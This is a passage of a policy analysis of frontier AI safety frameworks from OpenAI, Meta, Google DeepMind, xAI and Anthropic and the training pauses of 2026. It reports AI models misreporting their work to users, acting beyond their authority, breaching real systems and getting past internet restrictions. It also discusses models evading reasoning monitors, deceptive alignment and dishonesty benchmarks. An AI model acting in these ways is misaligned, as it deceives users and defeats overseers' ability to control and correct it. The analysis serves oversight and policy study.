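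Meta's second framework comes close to this. It keeps the same four criteria but adds loss of control, restricted to failures that Meta considers "identifiable and measurable". Meta asks whether people could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in operation, rather than trying to predict what a rogue model would do. In one scenario, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use, so Meta treats an obstacle to measurement as a danger in itself. It lists the ability to recognise a test among the warning signs.

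Meta calls its threat modelling for loss of control nascent and leaves other scenarios for further research. Better methods may have allowed Meta to add loss of control to its list of dangers. But Meta had used the same criteria in 2025 and left it off, so how measurable a danger is depends partly on how the developer describes it.

### Which danger came first

Developers also had a simpler reason to start with misuse. Models became able to help a novice before they became able to act alone for long. A novice who wants to make a weapon does the physical work and supplies the money and persistence. The model only has to answer questions, and the person may notice some of its mistakes and ask again. A model working alone has to carry out the whole plan.

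A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error would complete a ten-step plan about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only about 0.6% of the time. It could still be very useful to someone who checked its work.

OpenAI's tests fit this order. It found that two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. It later described versions of its research agent, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices when tested without mitigations. OpenAI therefore had evidence about biological risks while its worries about long-range autonomy were mostly about future models.

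Misuse was the nearer danger, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic and OpenAI first treated models as possibly past a biological threshold in May and July 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year later, in July 2026. But the break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so catastrophic misalignment may be further away than that gap suggests.

Timing is a good reason to work on biology first, but a weaker reason to have no binding threshold for long-range autonomy, because developers write frameworks to prepare for models they don't yet have. Meta stated in 2025 that the catastrophic outcomes in its framework did not reflect what its models could currently do.

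### The dangers officials named

Companies had good reasons to pay attention to what worried governments, which held classified knowledge about weapons and could pass laws if they thought developers careless. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists warned that developers might reduce the perceived need for regulation by appearing safety-conscious. A company hoping for that result would benefit from addressing the dangers officials mentioned most.

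In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception or obfuscation (Federal Register, 2023). The U.S. government had therefore officially recognized a form of misalignment less than two months before OpenAI published its beta framework.

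Biden's definition also covered models whose developers had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in a comment published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) that people could often train such safeguards away for a few hundred dollars. Officials were listing dangers whether or not anyone had a remedy for them.

The order's practical instructions focused more on misuse than on misalignment. Biden told the Commerce Department to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the Energy Department to build tools for detecting whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. Neither instruction singled out deception. Until the government had its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication. Misalignment appeared in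 the definition, and in the reporting requirement through self-replication, but the new government tests were mainly for dangers that agencies already knew from work such as terrorism policy.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so it was no longer in force when OpenAI published version 2 that April. In 2026, Trump signed an order that provides for classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

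The next official request came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The publicity gave misuse a prominent place. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* gave misuse by "bad actors" as an example of what the companies would examine. The day after the companies made their promise, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, and the UK government gave building biological and chemical weapons as an example of severe risk.

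Companies that made the same promise in Seoul published very different lists of risks. Naver and xAI included loss of control, but Meta did not. Cohere focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. The promise explains why so many frameworks appeared by early 2025 much better than it explains their contents.

European and Californian rules had more effect on the content of the frameworks. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice lists loss of control alongside CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to meet both sets of rules.

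OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks as the EU's code. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also has three tiers for loss of control. A model at the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third tier, such monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control.

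Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had considered the threat models for some of these dangers too immature for binding thresholds. It still calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but legal duties led it to write down levels of deception that its own criteria had not included. That is good evidence for the government explanation in 2026, and it shows that a company can write a provisional threshold for a danger that is hard to measure.

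### Whether developers followed governments or advised them

Anthropic adopted its first safety framework the month before Biden signed his order, so governments did not invent these frameworks. The UK government then asked developers about such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and several companies published documents in response. The Frontier Model Forum credits experts in industry, academia and government with refining the idea.

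Companies wrote safety frameworks before lawmakers began to use them. New legislation increasingly uses the frameworks to hold companies accountable, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve frameworks against risk-management principles from other high-risk industries. California's law still leaves developers to describe their own thresholds.

The same exchange affected the choice of dangers. OpenAI says its risk assessment draws on feedback from the US government and on legal and policy mandates, which directly supports the government explanation. But it also lists the Frontier Model Forum, of which it is a member. Biden had instructed the Energy Department to consult private AI laboratories, as appropriate, when building its tests. When a company cites official concern about biological weapons, its own staff may have helped to form that concern.

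Governments had the most independent influence where companies could not do the work alone. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and Meta says threat modelling for certain catastrophic risks must involve government officials.

Government requests don't easily explain why the early frameworks put misuse first. The definition in Biden's executive order listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking, so a developer that copied it would have given misalignment an equal place. Government influence is a better explanation if it came through practical help. Agencies were preparing tests and expertise for weapons risks, and had much less to offer a company worried about deception.

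### Where the explanations differ

If developers set priorities by what they could measure, they would set binding thresholds for dangers they could test for but not fix, and put off dangers they could filter but not test for. If they set priorities by the remedies available, they would do the opposite in both cases. Nuclear weapons are an example of the second kind of danger, since OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about them but moved them to its Research Categories.

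If governments determined which dangers frameworks put first, the frameworks' categories would change soon after official texts did, even when tests and safeguards had not improved. A developer might also list more dangers in a document for regulators than in its own policy, as OpenAI did in 2026. If timing determined the order, rules on a danger would become firmer as models became able to cause it, whether or not anyone had found a safeguard. Each of these patterns would be hard to explain by the available safeguards alone.

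The case of biological weapons can't show which explanation is right, because all the explanations lead to the same result. Biologists could write tests, officials were worried, models were approaching the threshold, and by 2025 developers had classifiers. These factors also reinforced one another. Biden told the Energy Department to develop guardrails for models in the same paragraph of his order that dealt with testing for weapons. An expert who can list the steps in making a pathogen can use that list to write test questions and to train a classifier to block the answers.

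Hidden aims also don't help identify which condition led developers to include a risk in their frameworks, because all three conditions were unfavorable. In 2025 developers had no test that could rule out hidden aims and no safeguard they could show to be sufficient, and agencies had given them less practical attention than weapons. A category added to or dropped from the frameworks when only one of these conditions had changed would be more useful evidence.

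## Testing the explanations on categories kept, dropped and added

When developers revised their lists of risk categories, a few of the dangers they considered had a usable safeguard but no good test, or the reverse. Three of these cases come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dropped one category, demoted another and kept a third. The others come from the early history of the biology category and from changes at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

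### Biology: the category came before the classifier

Anthropic named catastrophic misuse as a danger in September 2023, and OpenAI named CBRN weapons that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that Google DeepMind (2025) later described as "primarily focused on misuse risk". Anthropic did not publish its classifier tests until early 2025, and it released its first model under the stricter protections that May, twenty months after naming the danger. A working classifier was therefore not what led these companies to list biological weapons.

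The frameworks probably influenced the development of safeguards more than the reverse. Anthropic linked its classifier research to its framework and had to hire heavily to be ready in time. OpenAI wrote the same sequence into version 2 of its framework, under which it starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has.

xAI was still partway through this sequence in August 2025, when it published its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025). The framework listed biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but xAI had a tailored safeguard only for the weapons. With specialists from SecureBio, RAND and other organisations, it had identified five steps towards a weapon, and its filters blocked detailed help with them. It was still looking for comparable steps in cyberattacks. Meanwhile, it relied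 on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside tests had found them less capable at hacking than a human professional.

A developer can name a danger without taking on much of a burden while its models are too weak to cause it. OpenAI judged that its models were still too weak to cause CBRN harm in April 2025. During the CBRN category's first sixteen months, OpenAI therefore had to run tests, but no release depended on a working safeguard.

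Refusals and account bans existed in 2023 and might have been enough to influence the choice of categories. They took little effort to implement, and xAI reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data. Refusals were weak against jailbreaks, but a company could still have reasoned that it had a first defence against misuse that it could improve, and no such defence against deception.

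The availability of safeguards would explain a preference for misuse over misalignment, but not why developers chose pathogens and hacking over fraud, since refusals and bans apply to fraud just as well. It also fits badly with the 2023 lists from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both included autonomous capabilities, because banning a user does nothing about a model that acts on its own. Refusals and bans may have made developers more comfortable making promises about misuse, but they probably did not determine which risks went on the lists.

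### Persuasion: OpenAI dropped a category that had safeguards

OpenAI's 2023 framework listed persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. Version 2 dropped it and did not move it to the Research Categories.

The remedy explanation seems to predict the opposite, because using a model to manipulate people is misuse, and OpenAI already had rules and enforcement against it. OpenAI prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated and disrupted influence operations. It said it would continue to handle persuasion through these policies, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying.

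OpenAI's main reason for dropping persuasion was that its framework covers only severe harm and persuasion did not meet its criteria. It added that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its own contributions, such as its work with C2PA, a body concerned with recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

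The second reason makes the case less clear. If society has to solve the problem, OpenAI was close to saying that it couldn't solve it alone, and the remedy explanation would predict the removal. Persuasion is also harder to filter than chemistry, because a manipulative leaflet can look like ordinary advertising copy. But the explanation doesn't predict much if it can count the same rules and bans as a remedy or as no remedy, depending on what the developer did.

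Mowshowitz objected strongly to the removal of persuasion. The only technical ground he could find for it was the criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the purpose of that criterion, since people can often repair a harm after it starts. But he argued that persuasion may be different, because people a model has persuaded will not want to undo its influence. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince them that it wasn't persuasive. He did not believe society could deal with such a model, and he wanted OpenAI to keep persuasion at least as a Research Category.

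OpenAI had no model at the Critical level for self-improvement, yet it kept that category. So it couldn't justify dropping persuasion just by replying that no model in 2025 was nearly so persuasive.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework five months later. Google DeepMind (2025) says the addition put into practice its earlier research on identifying and evaluating how AI manipulates people. Asked how Google was limiting the danger, a company representative described new tests, including studies with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This is good evidence for the measurement explanation, since Google DeepMind could point to tests more readily than to a remedy.

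Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not disagree much about the facts. In the 2026 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It gave these as reasons not to require very costly security. OpenAI had used a similar point to help justify leaving persuasion out of its framework. Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

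OpenAI later covered persuasion again, in a 2026 document for regulators that includes harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice does. This fits the government explanation but doesn't show why OpenAI had removed the category.

### Nuclear weapons: refusals were in place

OpenAI's beta framework grouped nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones. Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it builds safeguards against high-risk requests about weapons and tests how well its models refuse them.

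OpenAI reasoned that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI planned to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk. It prioritised research on nuclear weapons over research on radiological weapons because it expected nuclear weapons to cause much more harm.

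This decision is strong evidence against the remedy explanation, because refusals were already available and the category still lost its binding thresholds. It also counts against a simple version of the government explanation, because nuclear threats have worried governments for longer than almost any other danger and were among those in President Biden's order. The measurement explanation fits best, though governments held the knowledge a good test would require.

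However, part of OpenAI's reasoning concerns the size of the risk, since a model that explained a bomb perfectly could not supply the uranium. Meta makes the same argument in its 2026 framework, which lists nuclear and radiological risk as an emerging area and calls access to materials a strong bottleneck. In 2025, xAI concluded that its models posed a generally acceptable nuclear risk, citing international controls and its reasonable confidence that the models had not been trained on secret nuclear information. Both companies were relying on safeguards that governments run. On that view, a binding threshold adds little because those safeguards already work.

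The demotion also had little downside for OpenAI, since the refusals stayed in place. Secrecy did not force every developer to make the same change, since Google DeepMind still includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN threshold.

### Self-improvement: a category without a deployable mitigation

OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category but separated it from the rest of model autonomy. It said it did this because the risk from self-improvement was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and because the tests for it differed from those for long-range autonomy and self-replication.

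A developer can observe its own research, which gives it evidence about self-improvement that it lacks about deception. This helps explain how self-improvement could meet a criterion that requires measurable risks, even though OpenAI described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether a model has reached its AI-research levels, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such work. xAI proposed to publish figures such as the share of its code that its models write. So self-improvement's place on the list fits the measurement explanation fairly well but doesn't fit the remedy explanation.

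The category's duties fit the remedy explanation much better. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. At that level, OpenAI requires only security controls. It described High as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical. Mowshowitz pointed out that these rules would let OpenAI offer public access to a model just short of a superhuman AI researcher, provided it had protected the model from theft, although he thought ordinary commercial caution would stop it.

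OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level also covers biology and cybersecurity, but it is more demanding here because OpenAI had no obvious safeguard that would let it resume. This counts against the idea that developers avoid committing to a pause over a danger they can't fix.

OpenAI's promise to stop carries less weight because no OpenAI model was at Critical in 2025, and the company expected to update the framework again before any model got there. Google DeepMind has promised more cautiously. For a model that can automate its AI researchers' work, it requires acceptable risk before outside release or high-risk use inside the company, but "not further development". It also recommends much stronger security at that point, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

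### Meta: misuse categories and open weights

Meta's choice of categories is the hardest for the remedy explanation to account for. When Meta published its first framework in February 2025, it intended to keep releasing models openly. Refusals and account bans can't restrict people who download the weights, so a developer that preferred risks it could fix should have been wary of misuse thresholds. Yet Meta listed only misuse risks, namely cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

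The framework had three levels:

- **Critical ("stop development"):** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the way it planned to deploy the model. Meta would restrict access to a small number of experts and pause while it checked whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If there were none, it would not develop the model further until it had found adequate mitigations.
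- **High ("do not release"):** The model would give significant help towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta would keep it within a core research team and try to reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Moderate ("release"):** The model would not give significant help.

Meta's main response to a dangerous model, then, was to withhold it, and it accepted that response for misuse. The remedy explanation can hold only if the commitment was unlikely to burden Meta much. "Uniquely enable" was a demanding test, because a model that made an attack much easier would not meet it if the attacker could have succeeded without the model. One cyber scenario required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged the cyber threshold very high and the mitigations unpromising. Meta could also, in principle,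 lower a model's rating by changing its plans, for example by keeping the weights private and running the model behind filters in its own products.

Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In its change log, Meta states that every threshold now permits it to proceed if it has validated mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard. More models should meet the new standard, so the framework applies sooner, though its wording is less severe.

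The response changed less than the new labels suggest. The 2025 version also let Meta resume development once it had adequate mitigations, and the 2026 version still bars Meta from continuing without them.

The new version deals with open weights more directly. Before an open release, Meta will assume that attackers can retrain the model, and it will do such training itself to estimate the most the model could do. But the protections the new version describes, such as filters on requests and answers, rate limits and identity checks, mostly work only while Meta runs the model. Its sample standard for biology is safe responses to at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% under each of a range of typical attacks, but any refusal rate means little once somebody has retrained the model.

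In practice, a model above the moderate level would probably have to stay closed. As Meta described closed releases with filters in more detail, its wording moved from stopping to proceeding with safeguards. The remedy explanation would predict this change in how developers write their duties. But that explanation doesn't account for why Meta chose misuse in 2025, when the company planned to publish its weights. Meta said then that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than theoretical risks, which is closer to the measurement explanation.

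### Misalignment: named first, with few duties

Google DeepMind's February 2025 levels for deceptive alignment came with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, a safeguard that works while the model stays in use. This fits the remedy explanation, because the company added misalignment to its framework once it had a response other than pausing.

At first, in version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind called the misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them, meaning no rule for deciding when the remaining risk was low enough to go ahead. Most of its other levels were part of such a rule. A model could therefore have reached a misalignment level without the framework determining whether Google could release it.

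The April 2026 revision, the only version without a press release according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, changed this. A model now reaches the stealth level if it can understand its own situation and get round basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company will then review the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use, and add measures such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. The level now has a lower grade, but it also has a rule for accepting risk, which it lacked before.

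xAI's version was odder. It made loss of control one of its two main categories in August 2025, while calling the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It also conceded that sound tests were difficult to build. On a strict reading of the measurement explanation, xAI should have left the category out.

xAI chose a criterion it could measure, the model's score on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time. For biology and chemistry, the model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. The two tests measure different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a standard that allows lying in 49% of cases is weak. xAI's safeguards were to train its models to be honest and follow an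 order of priority among instructions, and to tell them in a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) not to deceive users.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a review published within about two weeks, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems right, since a model could tell the truth under pressure in a questionnaire and still conceal a plan that mattered to it. xAI did not keep even to this weak standard. A later addition to the review reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 the following week with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and was meant for programming rather than general use. Those may be reasonable grounds for thinking the release safe, but the framework did not include them as exceptions.

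Regulation explains much of the later revisions. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) published a version written to comply with California's transparency law, keeping the same two categories. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still treated loss of control as one of two main risks and added an assessment of harmful manipulation. In June, xAI (2026) adopted four risk domains that it attributed to the EU's code. This version no longer gives a figure for honesty in its sections on loss of control, or for restricted questions in its section on weapons. Microsoft's framework, revised in February 2026, also has a threshold for loss of control.

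The government explanation therefore accounts well for the category's spread in 2026, but less well for its first appearance at Google DeepMind, which named deceptive alignment before either the EU's code or California's law took effect.

Meta's 2026 standards are about as loose as xAI's were. For example, once a model can do two hours of a software engineer's work, or carry out a hidden harmful task alongside the one its user requested, Meta requires it to score at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test Meta calls Agent Misalignment. Meta says it may revise these numbers as its methods mature. Unlike xAI, Meta does tie them to abilities that would make a dishonest model dangerous.

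### How much six cases can show

OpenAI made its three decisions in one document, under one set of criteria, so they are closer to one observation than to three. If OpenAI wrote the criteria to fit a list it had already chosen, all three cases would be misleading in the same way.

The companies also copy one another. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta and adapted its reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind cites both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. xAI's 2026 framework describes weapons risk as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of" a threat, the same words Google DeepMind had used in April. When several developers choose the same category, some may have done so only because they thought a respectable framework should contain it. METR found capability thresholds and similar components in most of the twelve policies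 it compared, which would also be likely if later companies used earlier policies as templates.

Nearly all the evidence about motive also comes from the companies themselves, and the reasons they give, such as classified information or severity, could be both sincere and convenient.

The cases are therefore more useful for ruling out strong claims than for ranking the explanations. The nuclear case and Meta's first framework show that a deployable mitigation was neither sufficient nor necessary for a framework to include a misuse category. But the cases can't show how often available mitigations influenced a decision alongside other reasons.

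| Case | What the developer did | Stated reason | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Anthropic and OpenAI named it in 2023, well before they had tested classifiers | OpenAI: grouping risks by domain allows tailored mitigations | Counts against a remedy already in hand; an expected remedy remains possible |
| Persuasion | OpenAI removed it in 2025; Google DeepMind added manipulation that year | Did not meet the criteria for severe harm; needs solutions across society | Measurement for Google DeepMind's addition; government for its return at OpenAI; remedy unclear |
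| Nuclear and radiological | OpenAI moved it to the Research Categories, with refusals in place | Classified knowledge and physical barriers | Measurement; counts against remedy |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI kept it, with only security controls at High and a halt at Critical | Distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable | Measurement for the category; remedy for the light duties at High |
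| Open-weight misuse | Meta chose cyber, chemical and biological risks in 2025, then replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations" in 2026 | Focus on the most urgent outcomes | Counts against remedy for the choice; some support for it in the revision |
| Misalignment | Google DeepMind and xAI named it in 2025 with weak criteria; Meta added it in 2026 | Early and speculative, but worth monitoring | Remedy and measurement for the weak duties; government for its later spread |

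## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

Adding a danger to a framework requires little of a developer until one of its models reaches the threshold for that danger. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models reached such a threshold, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work because their models had misbehaved badly. If developers had good remedies for misuse and poor ones for misalignment, we would expect them to have released dangerous but obedient models with safeguards and held back models that overstepped their instructions.

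On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in internal tests.

### Two Astra models

Astra could clearly do damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which the model found unknown security holes in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, with experts supervising but not advising it. The test copy of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In separate tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra did not successfully attack a fully hardened target, so OpenAI's rating may have been slightly cautious.

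OpenAI kept this ability in the model and controlled who could use it. In its ordinary form, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a security hole. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for authorised defensive work, it completed 92%. OpenAI also made the ordinary model harder to trick, measuring a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It released the model even though it expected these safeguards to initially obstruct legitimate work more than it wanted.

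Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

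OpenAI couldn't deal with this by vetting its customers, since a vetted bank would receive the same false reports as anyone else. The monitoring it had added for GPT-6 Astra's customers might have helped, but the monitor runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from companies that build on the model, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the agent. A model that often overstepped would also trigger the monitor often and keep interrupting customers.

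On these facts, the two decisions fit the remedy explanation well, because OpenAI could keep Astra's dangerous ability from most users but could not offer GPT-6.1 Astra without its dishonesty.

### Other differences between the two decisions

OpenAI had less to lose by withholding the second model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would not lose all of the work. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example would lose $100,000 a day by withholding a new flagship, or $3 million over 30 days. If a minor upgrade were worth only $10,000 a day, the same delay would cost $300,000. A fault may therefore justify holding back the upgrade but not the flagship.

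Skipping an upgrade was probably more than a minor setback for OpenAI, though, because it was already behind. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models at the time with Claude Opus 5.5.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product even if it never causes a catastrophe, and companies cancel bad products even without a safety framework. If Altman's account is right, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles severe risks.

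OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. Jain compared the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still have behaved better than Sol. If it did, OpenAI released Sol and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had raised its standard over the summer.

GPT-6 Astra's release also involved concerns about both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI had delayed it for extra safety work aimed partly at misaligned behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI may have required both models to pass on misuse and on alignment, a standard that only Astra met.

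Misuse and misalignment failures need different fixes. If a model fails on misuse, the developer can often add a classifier or restrict access without changing the model. After GPT-6.1 Astra's results, OpenAI instead planned more training and a later release.

### The rule about halting development

On a strict reading of the halt rule in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Astra's abilities required the company to stop work on it, regardless of its alignment.

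OpenAI did not mention this rule when it announced its response on 7 August, or in its posts of 18 August and 1 September. In the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security controls. Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. The framework had in fact promised a halt.

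OpenAI can reasonably argue that it never had a Critical model without a standard for it. The rule applies until the company has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them all, and OpenAI had listed stricter controls by 7 August. It also did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, in the same post in which it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

This defence lets the company choose when the rule takes effect. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before the formal rating. If a developer waits until its safeguards are ready to announce the rating, a halt that begins with the rating will rarely stop anything. OpenAI did apply the stricter controls while it was still uncertain, as Anthropic had done with its biological safeguards. But in its posts it described what it had done for Astra without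 setting out a general Critical standard that the next model would have to meet.

Another provision could have justified the release. When version 2 appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI argued on 1 September that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk from Astra, and did not rely on this provision.

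OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The partial slowdown also gave OpenAI time to improve its protections against misaligned behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to concerns about misuse.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

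Several of the stops in 2026 involved reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it scores on tasks. This training often gives models tools and lets them act, so a badly behaved model can do damage before it is released.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it | Length or ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI: internal access to a model for long-running tasks | Unwanted actions by the model | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
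| July | OpenAI: research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | A restricted form returned fairly quickly; the rest case by case |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Restarted under new safety and security requirements |
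| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra below the new security standard | Astra's possible Critical rating | Until each piece of work complied; many had not by 18 August |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed breaches of real systems during evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
| After 20 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
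| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority | No release; further training planned |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. A few staff had been using a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It also improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

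Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pauses came after the break-in, which affected Hugging Face and four unnamed services. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a wider tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Smaller training runs continued while the largest one was on hold, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

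According to Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in an OpenAI training run queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press also reported the condition for resuming. OpenAI said the pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling that model's release was a separate decision.

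No entry in the table followed from a customer misusing a model. Most followed from models acting outside their limits, and even the August restrictions on Astra were partly meant to contain the model itself. This is good evidence that misalignment led to pauses in 2026. But customers can misuse a model only after its release, so such misuse would rarely lead a developer to stop a training run. Some of the pattern would therefore exist however good the remedies for either problem were.

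OpenAI's pauses were also narrower than the remedy explanation implies. It mostly stopped particular kinds of work for a few weeks, rather than stopping everything indefinitely as a developer worried about misalignment may fear. Even so, OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It ended the pauses mainly through work on isolation, monitoring and alignment training, much of which it could reuse for the next model. Classifiers against biological misuse also took time to build, but Anthropic built them before the release that needed them, whereas OpenAI had not done the equivalent work on containment before its agents got out.

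### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. It argued in its new policy that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong mitigations "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios). In June the company called for a global pause in AI development, which is consistent with its objection to one company pausing alone.

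Two months later, Anthropic paused some of its own work, although it had no pledge to do so. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed the halt to outside cyber evaluations and the pause in higher-risk training environments. By then, Anthropic had found that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI still had a halt rule in its framework, but it had responded to a Critical model by slowing down.

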